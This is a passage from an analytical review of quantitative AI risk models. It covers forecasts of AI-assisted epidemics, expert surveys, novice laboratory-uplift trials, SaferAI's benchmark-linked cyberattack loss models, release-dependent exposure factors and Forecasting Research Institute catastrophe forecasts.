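Righetti puts D at 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. He does not make clear in the main text whether 2.5 million is a mean or a median, but he calls it a "range mean" in the appendix, and he notes in the instructions for reviewers that a lognormal distribution with this range has an average of 2.7 million. (A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve.) The median of that distribution is 1 million, the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale. Only about a quarter of epidemics would kill more than 2.5 million people, so an analyst who mistook the figure for a median would draw the curve twice as high at that point as it should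 be.

The distinction also explains why his headline figure of 2,000 expected deaths a year is lower than 0.15% of 2.5 million, which is 3,750. The 2,000 is the median of the simulation results, and the mean is higher because a few results are very large.

In a further scenario, AI also crosses a threshold for virus discovery, meaning it can help identify a virus that might cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19. The yearly probability of an epidemic rises a little more, to 1.3%. The range for deaths widens to between 100,000 and 100 million, with a central figure of 10 million.

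The table shows the three scenarios as F-N curves, calculated by assuming that deaths follow lognormal distributions cut off at 100 million. These distributions have averages of 2.6 million deaths for the first two scenarios and 9.8 million for the third, close to the figures in the report.

| Deaths (at least) | Baseline, per year | AI helps with laboratory work and planning, per year | AI also helps with virus discovery, per year |
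|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 670 | 1 in 95 | 1 in 77 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 700 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 81 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 190 | 1 in 110 |
| 10 million | 1 in 13,500 | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 300 |

Help with laboratory work and planning makes epidemics of every size seven times as frequent, so on logarithmic axes the curve moves up without changing shape. Virus discovery also changes the shape, because it makes epidemics with 10,000 or more deaths only about a quarter more frequent but those with 10 million or more about six times as frequent. An analyst who tracked only the yearly probability of an epidemic would miss most of this change. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. All three curves lie far above the British and Dutch criterion lines, which regulators designed for single industrial sites.

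The first two curves have the same shape because Righetti uses the same distribution of deaths for all three groups of attackers. One reviewer thought that molecular biologists with PhDs could cause a hundred or a thousand times as much harm as STEM graduates. In that case, AI would make the curve steeper as well as higher, because most of the epidemics it adds would be relatively small. At the far right of the plot, which only the PhDs' epidemics would reach, the frequency would just double, because AI doubles the PhDs' laboratory success rate.

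The table also uses central estimates of the yearly probability, while F is strictly an average. The ranges extend further above the central estimate than below it. If they are roughly lognormal, the average probabilities are about 0.35% at baseline and 2.6% after AI crosses the first two thresholds, so both curves should be more than twice as high.

The shape of the curves is uncertain too. An appendix table labels the distribution of deaths "Average Epidemic Severity", so the range may reflect uncertainty about the average epidemic rather than variation between epidemics. If so, individual epidemics would vary more than the table shows, and the most extreme ones would be more frequent.

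### A survey about hypothetical results

The other 2025 study asked people for the probability of the whole event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Most of the experts had doctorates, and the institute chose the generalists for their results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

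Respondents first gave the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave it again for each of 13 scenarios in which AI achieved a particular result in the first quarter of 2026. In some scenarios the result was a test score, and in others AI had enabled a certain share of non-experts to produce influenza virus.

The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3% as a baseline and at 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

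The median expert estimated the risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to produce influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% for the same AI capability if two kinds of safeguards were also in place. AI companies would keep the weights of their most advanced models private and protect the models against users' attempts to get round their restrictions, and major economies would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

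Each scenario also fixes a date. A respondent told that AI would match top virologists by early 2026 could infer that progress was fast and that models would be even better by 2028. The 1.5% estimate may partly reflect that expected progress, so it would not necessarily apply if AI achieved the same score in 2031. In the earlier notation, the survey estimates F(N | c, t) at a single severity, 100,000 deaths.

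At that severity, the baseline curve derived from Righetti's model gives 0.14%, about half the survey's 0.3%. He suggests that part of the gap comes from laboratory accidents, which he excluded. He made his overall estimate without knowing the survey's, but he based several inputs on the same respondents' answers to narrower questions. The rough agreement between the studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups of people would be.

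### A test result that came early

Most respondents did not expect AI to match top virologists until after 2030, but by April 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had found that OpenAI's o3 model already could. By then, AI could probably also perform strongly on long-form questions about biological threats, another capability the survey covered.

The respondents had separately estimated the risk at a given capability and the date AI would reach it. The early result showed that most of them were wrong about the date, but it did not test their risk estimates. A curve of risk by date combines the two estimates, so an error in the dates also makes the risk shown for each date wrong.

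Suppose that one forecaster gave a 5% chance that AI would match the virologists by early 2026, and put the 2028 risk at 1.5% if it did and 0.24% if it did not. The weighted average is

0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × 0.24% = 0.3%

Once o3 matches the virologists, the higher conditional figure gets 100% of the weight and the estimate rises fivefold to 1.5%, although neither conditional figure has changed. A time-indexed curve based on the old forecast dates would have stayed near 0.3% until the 2030s. A regulator who tied extra safeguards to the test score would have acted in 2025, at least five years before one who tied them to the forecast date.

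(The 5% is invented, but it could not have been much larger. A forecaster who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI achieves the result cannot consistently put the chance of that result above 20%, because 20% of 1.5% already makes up the whole 0.3%.)

In practice, forecasts of the risk do not seem to have jumped. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report another survey by the same institute. It began after o3's result and had 77 respondents, who were superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. Their median forecast of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader event: a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

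The two groups were different, and some people in the second may not have known about o3's score or may not have thought it very important. Either way, the 1.5% was a poor guide to what forecasters would say once AI had achieved the result. Indexing by capability protects a risk estimate from errors about dates, but the estimate can still be wrong if the chosen test is a poor sign of danger.

### Test scores and laboratory work

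Someone who can answer questions about an experiment may still be unable to carry it out. Two studies from 2026 measured how much AI helps novices, one on computer-based tasks and the other in a laboratory, and got different results.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. The tasks included the Virology Capabilities Test. Zhang and colleagues recruited 10 people without a scientific background for the written and multiple-choice questions and 47 with scientific training for the coding tasks. Participants did all of the work on computers.

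*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial from the summer of 2025, in which 153 novices worked alone in a laboratory on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. Of these, 76 had only internet access, and the other 77 also had the leading AI models, with the filters for dangerous biology switched off. Only nine people completed the three core tasks, four with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%).

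AI may still have helped somewhat. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). Participants with AI also tended to get further through the procedures. But the models often gave them incorrect technical details, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

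The trial is the closest public test of Righetti's laboratory threshold, an increase of 10 percentage points. A standard 95% interval calculated from the two completion rates runs from about 10 points lower with AI to about 7 points higher, so a 10-point increase on these tasks looks unlikely for the models of mid-2025. The trial does not match the threshold exactly, since its participants were mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks instead of three months, and worked on a substitute for the full process. AI companies have since released much stronger models, which the trial did not test.

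Righetti was also one of the trial's two senior authors. In an article for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, he wrote that the result suggested that the current risk was lower than most experts had inferred from test scores. He also explained why a trial might understate what AI can do in the real world. Participants may be slow to learn to use the models well, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, although images might have helped them find mistakes. Other developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful.

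A trial is a slow way to measure capability. This one took a team of four more than a year, and AI companies launched four new leading models while it was running. Companies usually release a model only days or weeks after finishing it. METR's article therefore proposes laboratory trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of each model in between. Analysts can update a capability-conditional curve as soon as they have a test score, as they could have done for o3, but if they index it by laboratory results, the latest point may describe models that companies have already replaced.

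Parry and colleagues asked respondents to predict the trial's outcome. The median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share. The virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%, while the superforecasters predicted 16%. These respondents overestimated how useful AI would be in the laboratory, whereas forecasters in another survey underestimated how fast it would progress on a written test.

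After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey lowered their estimate of the 2028 outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents were also asked what they would think if a 2026 repeat of the trial with newer models had various results.

| Share of the AI group who complete the core tasks | Median yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak |
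|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

These estimates are also conditional on capability, measured here by what people can do with AI in a laboratory. The risk rises almost linearly, but a tenfold increase in the success rate only about quadruples it. That is plausible if much of the risk at the low end comes from accidents or from people who already have the skills. The last figure is close to the 1.25% that experts in the earlier survey gave if AI enabled half of non-experts to produce influenza virus, although the tasks and respondents were different.

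The same respondents expected a success rate of 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. At the slope in the table, that increase would add only about a tenth of a percentage point to the yearly risk. A curve indexed by date and based on these forecasts would again stay almost flat for years, and would be wrong if AI improved faster than the respondents expected.

### Few respondents and very small probabilities

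All of these estimates come from small groups. Eleven people reviewed Righetti's model, 68 answered the first survey and 77 the second. Respondents also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the second survey, a quarter of respondents put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Their answers moved closer together after they had seen the trial result and each other's forecasts. This may reflect both learning and conformity, and the survey cannot separate the two.

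More respondents would make the medians more stable but would not remove an error that most experts share. Before the trial, many experts overestimated how well novices would do even without AI. The median prediction for the internet-only group was 12%, almost twice the actual rate, and among virologists it was 30%. According to METR's article, measuring a baseline for novices was one of the trial's main benefits because experts had disagreed about it so much.

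People also find it hard to distinguish between very small probabilities, and some of the answers are hard to reconcile. In the first round of the second survey, the median estimates were that 27% of the AI group would succeed and that the outbreak risk was 0.3%. When respondents were asked to assume a success rate of 25%, their median estimate of the risk was 0.7%. The medians may come from different people, so individual respondents were not necessarily inconsistent. Still, the method may be too noisy to distinguish 0.3% from 0.7%.

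It would also take too long to check such estimates against events. The chance of ten years without a large human-caused epidemic is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%. Ten years without one would therefore be only slight evidence for the lower figure. It would take about 90 such years for the record to be three times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one.

A better check is to ask forecasters about related events whose outcomes they will soon know, such as test scores and trial results. Among Parry and colleagues' respondents, the 15 who predicted the laboratory trial most accurately gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18% before they learned its result and 0.10% afterwards, compared with 0.3% and 0.2% for all respondents. But people who are good at predicting a laboratory trial may not be good at predicting how many people will want to start an epidemic,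 which is one of the most uncertain numbers in Righetti's model.

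## Cyberattack losses as a function of benchmark scores

Cyberattacks happen every day and leave financial records, so researchers who model AI-assisted attacks have far more data to start from than those who model AI-assisted epidemics. In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published models of nine kinds of attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) estimates how the yearly losses from each kind change as AI systems improve on two public tests of hacking skill. It measures losses in US dollars, even for attacks on power grids that might also kill people.

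### Four factors and nine kinds of attack

Each model multiplies four factors:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

In a hypothetical example, 200 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 10% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. That makes 400 successful attacks a year and an expected loss of $200 million. If AI raised all four factors by 30%, the loss would nearly triple, because 1.3^4 is about 2.9.

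Each of the nine scenarios combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. The attackers range from an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 to the top cyber unit of a leading state. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that had been common in the past and left out those where they expected AI to make little difference. The scenarios are therefore not a fair sample of all cybercrime, and an average across them would probably overstate AI's effect.

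To estimate the chance of success, they divide each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' goals. They assume that every step has to succeed, so they multiply together the chances of each step, conditional on success in the step before. Seven steps with a 70% chance each give an overall chance of 8%. If AI raised each chance to 77%, the overall chance would almost double, to 16%.

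The baseline describes attackers who get no significant help from AI. Its figures come from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, and mostly date from before criminals used AI widely. A specialist reviewed each model. The records have large gaps because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

### From test scores to losses

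The two tests are Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws that outsiders reported to companies for a reward. Murray and colleagues ranked the tasks in each by difficulty, using the fastest human team's time for Cybench. BountyBench has no such measure, so they had a language model rank its tasks in several ways, combined the rankings and asked a cybersecurity expert to check part of the result.

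They then link each factor to one of the tests and ask experts what the factor's value would be if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a certain level of difficulty. The experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range.

Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, in which attackers lock a firm's files until it pays. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of difficulty, then did so again after a group discussion. SaferAI's own summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, reports that this took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, descriptions of five imaginary specialists and asked it to answer as each of them.

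A Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which others, connects the test scores to the factors and the factors to the loss. A Monte Carlo simulation then calculates the loss many times, each time picking one expert at random, drawing a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplying the values. Because each run uses only one expert, a pessimist's high estimates are multiplied with each other and not with another expert's lower ones.

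Murray and colleagues report results for two levels of capability. The "state of the art" setting represents the best AI of late 2025, and the "saturated" setting represents an AI that can solve essentially all the tasks in both tests.

Placing a real model on this scale requires a rough approximation. An OpenAI coding agent based on o3 had solved five BountyBench tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 in order of difficulty. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the method treats the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. The agent had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones.

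### Higher losses in seven of nine scenarios

At the state-of-the-art setting, expected losses rose above the baseline in seven scenarios and fell in two.

| Attack | Attackers | Expected yearly loss | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | Amateurs | Rises most | Rises |
| Data theft using bought passwords | One to three people | Rises | Does not rise |
| Stealing access to sell to other criminals | One to three people | Rises | Rises |
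| Overloading a company's online services | About ten professionals | Rises | Rises |
| Ransomware against small firms | About ten professionals | Rises | Rises |
| Ransomware against large firms | About ten professionals | Falls | Rises |
| Sabotage of a regional power company | Leading cyber institutions | Rises | Rises |
| Sabotage of a large power company | Leading cyber institutions | Rises | Rises |
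| Espionage against a defence contractor | Top unit of a leading state | Falls | Does not rise |

At the saturated setting, losses were significantly higher again. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause, partly because the simulated experts thought more attacks would draw more police attention.

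Murray and colleagues call the sizes of these increases illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Even the direction of some changes is doubtful. The simulated experts' explanation, that current AI could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, may be true. But their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which alone can lower an average.

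For factors such as damage, the method fits a distribution whose average is

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the most likely damage is $500,000 and the possible range is $100,000 to $3 million, the average is $850,000. If the range is instead $100,000 to $900,000, the average is $500,000. So if a simulated expert agreed with the baseline's most likely value but gave the narrower range, AI would seem to reduce damage by 41%. Murray and colleagues think this effect contributed to the falls in both scenarios.

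### Where simulated experts gave lower estimates

Human and simulated experts both made estimates for the scenario of ransomware against small firms. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower.

These differences multiply, so if the simulated estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were each 55% lower, their product would be about one-eleventh as large. In the full model, the human experts estimated larger increases in risk than the simulated estimates did at both settings, in places more than ten times larger, and the gap grew as the tasks became harder.

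The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did, perhaps because one language model played all five. They sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI that could solve a harder task, even though they had been told it could also solve all the easier ones. Unlike the humans' uncertainty, theirs did not grow steadily with capability.

If the same bias affects the other eight scenarios, their estimated losses are lower than human experts would have given. But the human estimates may be wrong too, and the lower estimates could be closer to the truth. SaferAI approached 43 experts to recruit nine, and one of them estimated that a factor would be a third of its baseline value with AI. In the laboratory trial of virus-making skills, most human forecasters had expected AI to help novices far more than it did.

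A reader who commented on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* doubted that the factors were worth estimating. The reader suggested asking experts directly for the yearly damage, as some surveys of cybercrime losses do, and letting them use everything they know about a model instead of two test scores. The reader also suspected that the number of attacks would rise sharply once an attack became profitable enough. The models largely leave out this kind of feedback because they treat the factors as independent, apart from each expert's general optimism or pessimism. But separate factors let a critic say exactly which one is wrong, which SaferAI gives as a main reason for publishing numbers.

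### Expected losses and the size of single attacks

These models output a probability distribution whose spread mainly reflects how unsure the experts are about the average yearly loss. This is easy to confuse with a risk curve, which requires the spread of losses from one attack to the next.

In the earlier invented example, 400 successful attacks a year cost $500,000 each. The table compares this with a case that has fewer ordinary attacks but a $1 billion attack once every 20 years.

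| | All attacks cost $500,000 | A few attacks cost $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks per year | 400 | 300 |
| $1 billion attacks per year | 0 | 0.05 |
| Expected yearly loss | $200 million | $200 million |

Suppose the experts think the true number of attackers is equally likely to be half or one and a half times the central estimate. The expected yearly loss is then equally likely to be $100 million or $300 million in both columns, so the method would give the same distribution for both, even though the second column has a billion-dollar attack every 13 to 40 years and the first has none.

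The expected loss can also be a poor guide to how AI changes the risk. If AI doubled the frequency of only the billion-dollar attacks, the expected loss in the second column would rise by 25%. If it doubled the frequency of only the ordinary attacks, the expected loss would rise by 75%, even though billion-dollar attacks would be no more frequent.

A curve of losses against capability requires both the yearly number of successful attacks and the distribution of damage at each level of capability. Murray and colleagues model the number of attacks, but they ask experts only for the average damage. They acknowledge that damage probably has a "fat tail", in which rare and very costly attacks account for much of the total, and that experts find it hard to allow for this when estimating an average. They suggest modelling the tail separately.

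*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's companion paper on the method, gives two examples of conclusions that such models might support. One is that if an AI model scores above a certain level, expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion with 90% confidence. The nine cyber models can produce statements of this form. The other is a probability that the damage in a given year will exceed some amount, which the cyber models could produce only if they also included how losses vary.

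### Test scores in 2026 and the evidence from real losses

AI has improved quickly on Cybench since SaferAI built its risk models. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of those it attempted in late 2025. In July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) put the top score at about 93% and rejected the test as a measure of further progress because models had saturated it. SaferAI's saturated setting corresponds to the 38th of the 42 tasks in its ranking, and a model that solved the easiest 93% would reach the 39th.

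How well 2026 models do on BountyBench is less clear. Anterola and colleagues list a top score of no more than five tasks out of 47, but this appears to be the same 2025 result that SaferAI used, so it is little help in placing 2026 models. BountyBench is the more important of the two benchmarks because the human experts' risk estimates depended much more on it than on Cybench.

Other tests suggest that the newer models are far more capable. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten. No model released before 2026 had completed it. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, these two models have saturated the test suite of the UK's AI Security Institute. Irregular, a company that tests AI models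 for security risks, warns in *FrontierCyber* that as models solve more of the established tests, it becomes harder to tell what their abilities mean for real-world risk.

The best AI models of 2026 have therefore reached or nearly reached the saturated setting on one test and may have done so on the other. If they have reached it on both, and attackers can use them without restrictions, SaferAI's risk models imply losses well above those at the late-2025 setting. For example, in the scenario of sabotage at a large power company, the simulated experts thought that the AI of late 2025 could not yet help with sophisticated break-ins but that AI at the saturated setting probably could.

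Real losses are a weak test of this prediction. SaferAI had not compared its risk models with incident data when it published its summary. Murray and colleagues point out in the companion paper that if a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly losses do not change, researchers can review the model. But the prediction assumes that attackers have full access to the AI and use it, and that defences stay the same. If losses did not rise, the cause could be effective safeguards, slow adoption by criminals or better defences.

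The data are also too imprecise to show most changes. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. By comparison, victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. If one type of attack accounted for 1% of the central estimate, or $5 billion, and AI made it ten times as costly, the world total would rise by only 9%, far less than the uncertainty in the estimate.

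Data on a single type of attack would be more useful, though they can change a lot for reasons unrelated to AI. Ransomware payments passed $1 billion in 2023 and then fell by about 36% the next year, according to figures from the analytics company Chainalysis that Murray and colleagues cite. Swings of that size could easily hide a modest effect of AI, but probably not a tenfold rise, at least for a common attack that victims usually report.

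### The same model released in different ways

SaferAI's models assume that attackers can use the AI freely, but their access depends on how its developer releases it. Anterola and colleagues add access to the calculation as part of a proposal for common minimum thresholds across AI companies, which they argue for because each company now writes its own. In April 2026, OpenAI's policy required extra safeguards for GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's had no cyber threshold that could apply to Mythos Preview, which did better on the simulated attack.

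They start with the expected extra harm from AI if anyone can pay to use the model through the developer's servers. They then multiply it by an exposure factor, s, for the way the developer actually releases the model:

expected extra harm = s × expected extra harm with public access

The factor depends on how many attackers get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can work and how often they escape detection, plus an allowance for leaks. It is 1 for public access and 2 for open weights, which anyone can copy and modify.

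| Release | Factor for low-skilled attackers | Factor for the most capable states | Extra loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 2 | $136 billion |
| Public access | 1 | 1 | $68 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.45 | $39 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 | 0.09 | $0.3 billion |
| Developer's own staff only | about 0 | about 0 | less than $0.01 billion |

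The figures are for a model as capable as Mythos Preview, so the rows differ only in how the developer releases it. Vetting keeps out nearly all low-skilled attackers but a smaller share of state agents, who can pose as legitimate customers. Vetting should therefore change the shape of the loss curve as well as its height.

This curve can be calculated from Anterola and colleagues' estimates for ten types of attack, though they do not draw it. In the table, every successful attack of a given type is assumed to cost the average for that type.

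| Extra attacks costing at least | Open weights, per year | Public access, per year | Vetted customers only, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 4.7 million | 2.4 million | 2,700 |
| $1 million | 9,000 | 4,500 | 41 |
| $50 million | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1 in 14 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 190 | 1 in 380 | 1 in 4,200 |

Restricting access from the public to vetted customers makes million-dollar attacks about 110 times rarer but billion-dollar attacks only 11 times rarer. Using a single exposure factor for the whole curve would hide this difference.

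The table also shows why expected loss and the frequency of large attacks need separate limits. Anterola and colleagues compare the extra yearly loss with $1 billion, a figure from a California law on catastrophic AI risk. With public access, the loss is $68 billion, and they calculate that safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to bring it down to $1 billion. But they acknowledge that the law's figure applies to a single incident. Most of the $68 billion comes from small frauds and thefts, and in the table AI adds a billion-dollar attack only once in 380 years.

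That last frequency depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs. If losses within each type instead follow a lognormal distribution with the same average, and about two-thirds of them lie within a factor of 2.7 of the median, the frequency rises to about once in 23 years, but the expected loss does not change.

Anterola and colleagues say that all their parameter values are illustrative. They chose the figures for the ten types of attack so that the baseline adds up to $500 billion, and they have no measurements to support the exposure factors. They also leave out any benefit that defenders get from AI. For attacks on large companies, they use the 60% success rate from the simulated network. They get 8.4% when they multiply the success rates of the separate steps, which they take from SaferAI's ransomware model, and they don't resolve this sevenfold difference.

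Capability has surprisingly little effect in the calculation. With public access, the extra loss is $50 billion for a model that never completes the simulated attack, $56 billion for one like GPT-5.5 and $68 billion for one like Mythos Preview. The increase is small because the calculation varies only the success rate of attacks on large companies and holds AI's help with common frauds constant. It is therefore a better guide to how release might affect losses than to how risk grows with capability.

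Their proposed cyber threshold is based on a model's success rate on the simulated attack, not on the dollar figures. A model would need extra safeguards once that rate was distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of its confidence interval was above zero. The computing budget and number of attempts would be fixed in advance. With the type of interval they use, a single success is always enough to cross the threshold, so the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would have about a 10% chance of crossing it in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100.

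For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues use the same equation but set no threshold that companies could apply today. They found no test that covers the whole process and still leaves room for scores to rise.

### A threshold based on the speed of progress

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues instead propose a limit on the rate of progress, because many risks could grow at once if AI systems took over much of the work of improving AI, and there is no precedent from which to estimate the harm. A company crosses the limit if AI makes its models improve at least five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months.

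This is a compromise between existing policies. OpenAI's threshold refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months", and Anthropic's refers to a doubled rate, measured over a year. If "several months" means three, both amount to one extra year of progress at the old rate ((5 - 1) × 3/12 = (2 - 1) × 1 = 1).

They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 145, and Mythos Preview, released 134 days later in April 2026, scored 161, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend, which they take from two older Anthropic models, was 16.4 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast. Mythos would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the threshold.

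This threshold combines capability and date because it depends on how much a score rises in a given time. The scores cannot show why progress sped up, and a company that bought far more computing power might cross the threshold without any automated research. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking for other causes, but they also argue that unusually fast progress may justify extra precautions whatever its cause, because it leaves less time to prepare for other risks.

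## Forecasts of AI catastrophe by date under slow and rapid progress

The epidemic and cyberattack estimates each cover one kind of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents forecasts of the chance of an AI catastrophe of any kind by a given date. They come from the ninth wave (19 May to 10 June 2026) of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey.

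### The panel and its questions

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The institute also surveys about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, according to *Introducing LEAP*.

In Wave 9, a catastrophe meant that over a tenth of humanity died within five years. At today's population, that is more than 800 million deaths. Forecasters estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, once assuming slow AI progress up to 2030 and once assuming rapid progress.

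In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed versions of the institute's scenarios. In its slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In its rapid scenario, AI finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world. A moderate scenario lies between the two. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today, but it need not be in wide use.

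The resulting forecasts depend on both date and capability, but they specify capability only for 2030.

### From cumulative chances to yearly rates

A cumulative probability can only rise with time, so it does not show directly whether the danger in a typical year is growing. To find out, an analyst can convert the forecasts into average yearly rates with the formula that links the hazard rate to cumulative probability. If the chance of a catastrophe is P1 by year t1 and P2 by year t2, then

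average yearly rate = ln[(1 - P1) / (1 - P2)] / (t2 - t1)

For rapid progress between 2030 and 2050, this gives ln(0.99/0.95)/20, or 0.21% a year. The first period lasts about 4.5 years, from the survey to the end of 2030. The table shows the median expert's forecasts and the rates they imply. The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which gives the same panel's forecasts without assuming a rate of progress.

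| Assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly rate to 2030 | Yearly rate, 2030–2050 | Yearly rate, 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.06% |

The Forecasting Research Institute says rapid progress increases risk roughly fivefold. That is right for risk by 2050 and by 2100, but the increase by 2030 is about twelvefold.

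Under rapid progress, the forecast yearly rate of catastrophe falls by about half after 2050. The forecasters may expect AI to become safer, but uncertainty about whether AI is dangerous could produce the same pattern by itself. Suppose a forecaster sees a 12% chance that advanced AI is dangerous, with a constant catastrophe rate of 2.2% a year, and an 88% chance that it poses no such risk. That forecaster should give 1.1% by 2030, 5.0% by 2050 and 9.7% by 2100, almost exactly the panel's medians. The average rate falls, even though the rate if AI is dangerous stays constant, because each year without a catastrophe makes it more likely that AI was never dangerous.

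The panel's single average for the years to 2030 could also hide a rapid rise within that period, like the one implied by forecasts from AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute began publishing these forecasts in September 2026, using the median of four leading models. It reports a median chance of an AI catastrophe of 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. These figures imply a rate of 0.01% in the first year and an average of 0.14% a year for the rest of the period to 2030. The rate then averages 0.29% a year until 2050 and 0.14% after that.

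The definition of a catastrophe allows the deaths to be spread over five years, which is longer than the first period. This limits how precisely anyone can date the risk.

### Capability after 2030

AI could be very capable by 2060 even if progress is slow up to 2030. In the panel's previous wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The definition required AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 for this agreement, if it happens, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2040 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065.

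Later progress could explain why the yearly rate of catastrophe in the slow scenario more than doubles after 2030. But if risk depended only on current capability, the slow scenario's rate should approach the rapid scenario's as its AI catches up. Between 2050 and 2100, the slow scenario's rate is still only about a fifth of the rapid scenario's.

The forecasters may think that slow progress up to 2030 would mean slow progress for the rest of the century. They may also think that the same AI would be safer if it arrived later, because governments and companies would have had longer to prepare. The medians are compatible with both views, so an analyst can't infer from them how dangerous a given level of capability would be in 2060.

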